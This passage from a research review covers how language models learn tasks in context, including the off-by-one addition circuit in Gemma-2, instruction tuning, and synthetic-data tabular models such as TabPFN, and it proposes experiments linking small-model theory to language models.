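One way round this is to alter a familiar task so that knowledge from training no longer gives the answer. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) did this in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, with 16 classification datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. Some prompts had correct labels, and others had random labels, which reveal the kind of task (say, judging whether a film review is positive) but not which label belongs to which input. In a third version, arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols replaced the labels, and the assignment changed with every prompt. A model can do well with random labels by recognising the task, but in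 the third version it has to learn the assignment from the examples.

Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about ten percentage points above the baseline with eight randomly labelled examples. Larger models and longer prompts hardly raised the score. Small models mostly did worse with arbitrary labels than with random ones, but the largest models did much better with arbitrary labels once they had 32 examples.

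So large models can learn an assignment of labels that training did not contain. But the distinction behind the labels is still one they learned in training. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad, for example, only has to learn the new names. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their "task learning" may be an advanced form of recognition.

Later studies looked for task recognition and task learning inside the models. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. This resembles the competition between circuits in small transformers, though the correlation doesn't establish that competition is the cause. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context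 Learning*, identified separate attention heads for each ability. The recognition heads align the model's internal state with the task's set of labels, and the learning heads then turn it towards the correct label. The distinction therefore corresponds to different parts of the network, but it doesn't show whether a given task was in the training data.

### Off-by-one addition

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) describes a more demanding test, in which the rule itself changes. Language models were given sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. A model that has picked up the new rule answers 7 rather than 6. Such sums are probably rare in training text, but nobody has shown that they are absent.

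The researchers tested Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4, in versions with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 100 prompts with up to 32 examples each and numbers up to 999. The correct final answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't copy it. All six models improved with more examples, and Llama-3 and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. Most of the later analysis used Gemma-2 on single-digit numbers, where it got 33% right with four examples and 86% with 16.

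The researchers looked for the parts of Gemma-2 that add the extra one. They took the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt with ordinary answers and patched it into a matching prompt with off-by-one answers. If this moved the answer from 7 back towards 6, the head had helped to add one. They then repeated the procedure to find which earlier heads supplied input to those heads.

The search identified 18 heads. Eight of them, called previous-token heads, act at the answer to each example and attend to the equals sign just before it. The researchers hypothesize that the model has already computed the ordinary sum at that equals sign, so these heads can record that the given answer, 3, differs from the expected 2. Six function induction heads act at the final equals sign, where they attend to the answers in the examples and bring the recorded difference to the new sum. Four consolidation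 heads in the last two layers seem to combine the information into an answer.

The circuit resembles the induction head in the Markov chain experiments, but its heads carry over the operation "add one" instead of copying a particular token.

### Disabling the heads

Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with the outputs the same heads produce during ordinary addition. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six randomly chosen heads made little difference. Gemma-2 therefore needs these heads to add the extra one, but not to do ordinary addition.

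The researchers also tested whether the heads could produce the effect when the prompt contained no sum. They used a trivial pattern such as "2=2, 3=", where the obvious continuation is 3, and added in the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones. Each head had a different effect. One made the next number up more likely, another favoured all larger digits, and another made the original digit less likely. Together they shifted the model's predictions towards the number plus one.

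The researchers found the same three kinds of head in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, though the consolidation heads in Mistral gave weaker signals. Even for Gemma-2, the circuit doesn't fully reproduce the model's behaviour, and the researchers did not work out what the feed-forward layers contribute.

### The same heads in other tasks

If the six heads only handled off-by-one sums, they would explain little about new tasks in general. Ye and colleagues therefore disabled them in four other tasks:

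- adding two to every sum instead of one
- answering multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one
- a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one two places later
- addition in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7

Accuracy fell substantially in all four tasks, and the model tended to go back to the ordinary version of the task. It kept some ability on the shifted multiple-choice questions and the cipher, so other parts of the network must help with those two.

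Gemma-2 also showed a weakness in base-8 addition, where it appeared to add in base 10 and then only sometimes correct the result. The researchers gave it 100 prompts for each of three kinds of sum, with 32 examples per prompt, and recorded which digits it changed.

| Last digits of the two numbers | Example in base 8 | Correction to the base-10 answer | Model changed the right digits |
|---|---|---|---|
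| Add up to less than 8 | 60 + 16 = 76 | None | 93% |
| Add up to 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50 | Both digits | 16% |
| Add up to 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43 | Last digit only | 14% |

When the six heads were disabled, the model made no corrections in the 300 cases. The heads therefore produce the corrections, but the model has largely failed to learn when to apply them. This would be hard to see from overall accuracy, because more than half of random two-digit sums in base 8 need no correction.

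### Which accounts the circuit supports

The result fits the composition account well, because the model combines addition, which it already knows, with a step it infers from the examples. It also supports the feature-learning account, because one set of heads serves several tasks and disabling those heads removes the model's ability to solve them. He et al. did not have such causal evidence for their circles of numbers.

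The Gemma-2 result doesn't show whether the Bayesian or the simplicity account is right about how training on a known pool of tasks leads to a general method. The Bayesian account could still hold if Gemma-2 had already learned the rule "add one to the result" from text and the prompt only made it more probable.

The small transformers in the parity experiments transferred to exponentially many new tasks only when they wrote out the steps, whereas Gemma-2 found the hidden step without writing any out. This may be because Gemma-2 could already add. Once a model has the ordinary sum, the extra 1 shows up as a constant difference between that sum and the answer in each example, while finding part of a parity rule gives no clue to the rest. In base-8 addition, the difference depends on the digits, and Gemma-2 mostly failed.

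### Instruction tuning

An older approach controls part of the training data. In 2021, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* introduced FLAN, and *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* introduced T0. Both projects further trained an existing language model on dozens of datasets rewritten as instructions. They excluded whole types of task from this training, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the training still improved performance on those types.

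This showed that training on many tasks can help models with others, but the held-out tasks were excluded only from the later stage of training. The earlier stage used huge amounts of text that could have contained similar tasks. The main tests also gave the models instructions without examples. The more recent translation test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoided the first problem by training a model from scratch, but examples in the prompt improved the model's scores only slightly.

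### Models trained on artificial tables

Researchers have more control over the training data when the task is predicting missing entries in tables. TabPFN is a transformer that takes a table as its prompt, uses the rows with known answers as examples, and predicts the answers for the other rows. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the main TabPFN models learn from synthetic tables. A program generates a random network of causes and effects, then uses it to produce the rows. A real table is therefore a new task for the model, and researchers don't have to check whether the training data included a copy of it.

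The first version of TabPFN, published in 2023, handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the second version was the first model of its kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Gradient-boosted trees are large collections of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and they had been the default method for decades. The latest version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns.

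TabPFN-3.5 also leads TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. Its lead of 130 Elo points over AutoGluon 1.6, a system that tunes and combines many models, corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. It takes a fifth of the time AutoGluon does.

Training on artificial tasks can therefore produce a practical method for real ones. But the result doesn't show how far the model can generalize beyond its training distribution, because its designers try to make the artificial tables resemble real ones. They also haven't released the program that generates the artificial tables, so outsiders can't measure how closely they resemble real ones.

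### Where the tabular models fail

The standard benchmarks split each table's rows at random into examples and queries. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, many with harder splits. In a grouped split, for instance, the queries come from a hospital or country that is missing from the examples. The tabular transformers, including TabPFN-2.6, did best on small tables with random splits. They lost to tree-based models and conventional neural networks on grouped splits and on tables with more than 100,000 rows.

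TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best conventional methods on grouped data and on data where the queries come later in time than the examples. Over tables of all sizes, tuned neural networks still lead on both kinds of data, and they also lead on large tables in general. Prior Labs added artificial tables with grouped data to the training set, so part of the improvement may come from training on that kind of task. The new version also has a larger network and a better way of representing table entries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

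*Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on populations that differed from those in the examples, such as voters from another region. Accuracy generally fell, by up to 0.06 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The paper concludes that training on real data gives no extra robustness, but it wrongly counts the TabPFN models as trained on real data, so its comparison can't support this conclusion.

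Most of these failures involve covariate shift or a rule that changes between the examples and the queries. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can learn a new rule when the examples represent it fairly.

### Which artificial tasks help

In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the training tasks by training the same small model separately on 40,000 artificial tables from each of several generators. They then tested it on real classification tables. The table gives its scores on the scale from 0.5 to 1.

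| Source of the training tables | 21 TabArena datasets | 31 OpenML datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN generator | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICLv2, a rival model's generator | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Several kinds of rule, one per table | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Several kinds of rule mixed within a table | 0.834 | 0.823 |

Every generator supplied the same number of tables, so the variety of rules made the difference. Goddard and colleagues likewise found that a large number of tasks could not make up for a narrow spread of tasks. But the scores here come from short training runs. The model trained on tables from the original TabPFN generator scored close to guessing, although the full TabPFN model, trained on far more tables from that generator, worked well.

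Resemblance between the artificial and real tables is a weaker guide. In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) described each table by 21 statistics, such as the share of missing entries and how strongly the columns relate to the answer. They counted a real table as covered if its statistics were close enough to those of an artificial one. TabICLv2's generator covered 58% of TabArena's classification tables, though the figure ranged from 37% to 84% under stricter and looser definitions of "close".

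Among the four models, those whose training tables were closer to the test table usually predicted better, mainly because TabICLv2 ranked first in both closeness and prediction. With each model's average closeness subtracted, the remaining differences mostly failed to predict which model would do best on a particular table. This gives little support to the idea that distance from the training tasks decides the outcome, although the 21 statistics used to measure closeness may leave out the features that matter.

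### Transfer from a single table

A model can learn to handle new tables by training on just one table. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a separate transformer on each of 88 real tables and tested them all on 107 others. A model trained only on a table of US colleges performed almost as well on the test tables as a random forest, a standard tree method. Training on a table from the same subject area as the test table gave no advantage.

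One table can supply many tasks, because any column can serve as the answer and any selection of the others as the inputs. Ten columns give about 5,000 combinations. With the table fixed, raising the number of combinations used in training from five to tens of thousands improved performance from barely above guessing to good. Removing 70% of the rows from the colleges table did little harm to performance, but removing 70% of the columns lowered it to that of a linear model.

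Shaheen and colleagues argue that this contradicts the Bayesian account, since the tasks in one table can't cover so many unrelated tasks. They propose that the model learns to find the rows most like the query and combine their answers. As evidence, they report that models better at finding relevant rows predict better, and that forcing a network to work in roughly this way has little effect on its performance.

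Their objection works against a prior that contains only the training tasks, but it doesn't rule out a prior over methods like the one Wurgaft and colleagues proposed, because finding similar rows is a method that can work on many tables. Finding similar rows also resembles the mechanism in Li and colleagues' proof, where attention selects examples that share the query's pattern. If tabular models only find similar rows, they should do poorly on rules such as parity, where nearly identical inputs can have opposite answers.

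### What the small experiments leave out

Even a complete account of the small regression models would explain only part of what language models do with a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues distinguish generalisation in what a model learns, in how the prompt presents it and in how the model then applies it. The regression experiments vary only what the model learns, because the prompt always presents the task as pairs of numbers and the model always applies it by predicting another number.

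A language model can receive the same rule as examples, an instruction or an explanation, and may handle each differently. Even small changes in presentation can affect accuracy. In an experiment Rezaee cites, researchers asked questions about graphs (networks of points and links) and changed only how the text described the graph. Accuracy varied by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the question.

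Applying a rule flexibly could mean learning it from whole numbers and using it on fractions or letters, or stating it in words or code. Lampinen and colleagues show that a language model can apply rules flexibly in simple cases. A transformer that predicts only numbers cannot state its rule, so the regression experiments do not test this ability.

### Measurements that would connect the two

The most direct way to link small-model results to language models would be to train a language model on published text together with a family of artificial tasks. For instance, researchers could add documents full of sums in which every answer is too high by a fixed number k, with k taken from a known list. Small random errors in the answers would give the memorising predictor a usable formula, much as noise does in linear regression. The researchers would also have to remove similar sums from the published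 text, which is feasible for such a narrow pattern.

They could then test values of k outside the list. As the prompt got longer, a model that had memorised the list would drift towards the nearest value on it, while one with a general method would settle on the new value. Varying the length of the list would show whether language models have a threshold like the one Raventós and colleagues found. Testing copies of the model saved during training would show whether the ability fades later in training.

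The same training runs could show where the function induction heads come from. Ye and colleagues suggest that puzzles and riddles in the training text may help these heads form. Researchers could train one model with puzzles and riddles and another without, then compare when the heads appear and whether disabling them has the same effect.

For tables, the obvious step is to combine two existing methods. Keeping the model fixed, as Bouadi and colleagues do, would show what it learns from each generator, and Zhao and colleagues' coverage measure would show which real tables each generator covers. If closeness matters, adding a new generator should improve performance more on the tables it newly covers than on the rest.

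Researchers could give a language model the same rule through examples, an instruction or a piece of code, and disable the same attention heads each time. If the model stopped following the rule in every case, the circuits found with examples would probably also explain much of how it follows instructions. If it stopped only when the rule came from examples, a theory based on example pairs would need a separate explanation of how the model follows instructions.
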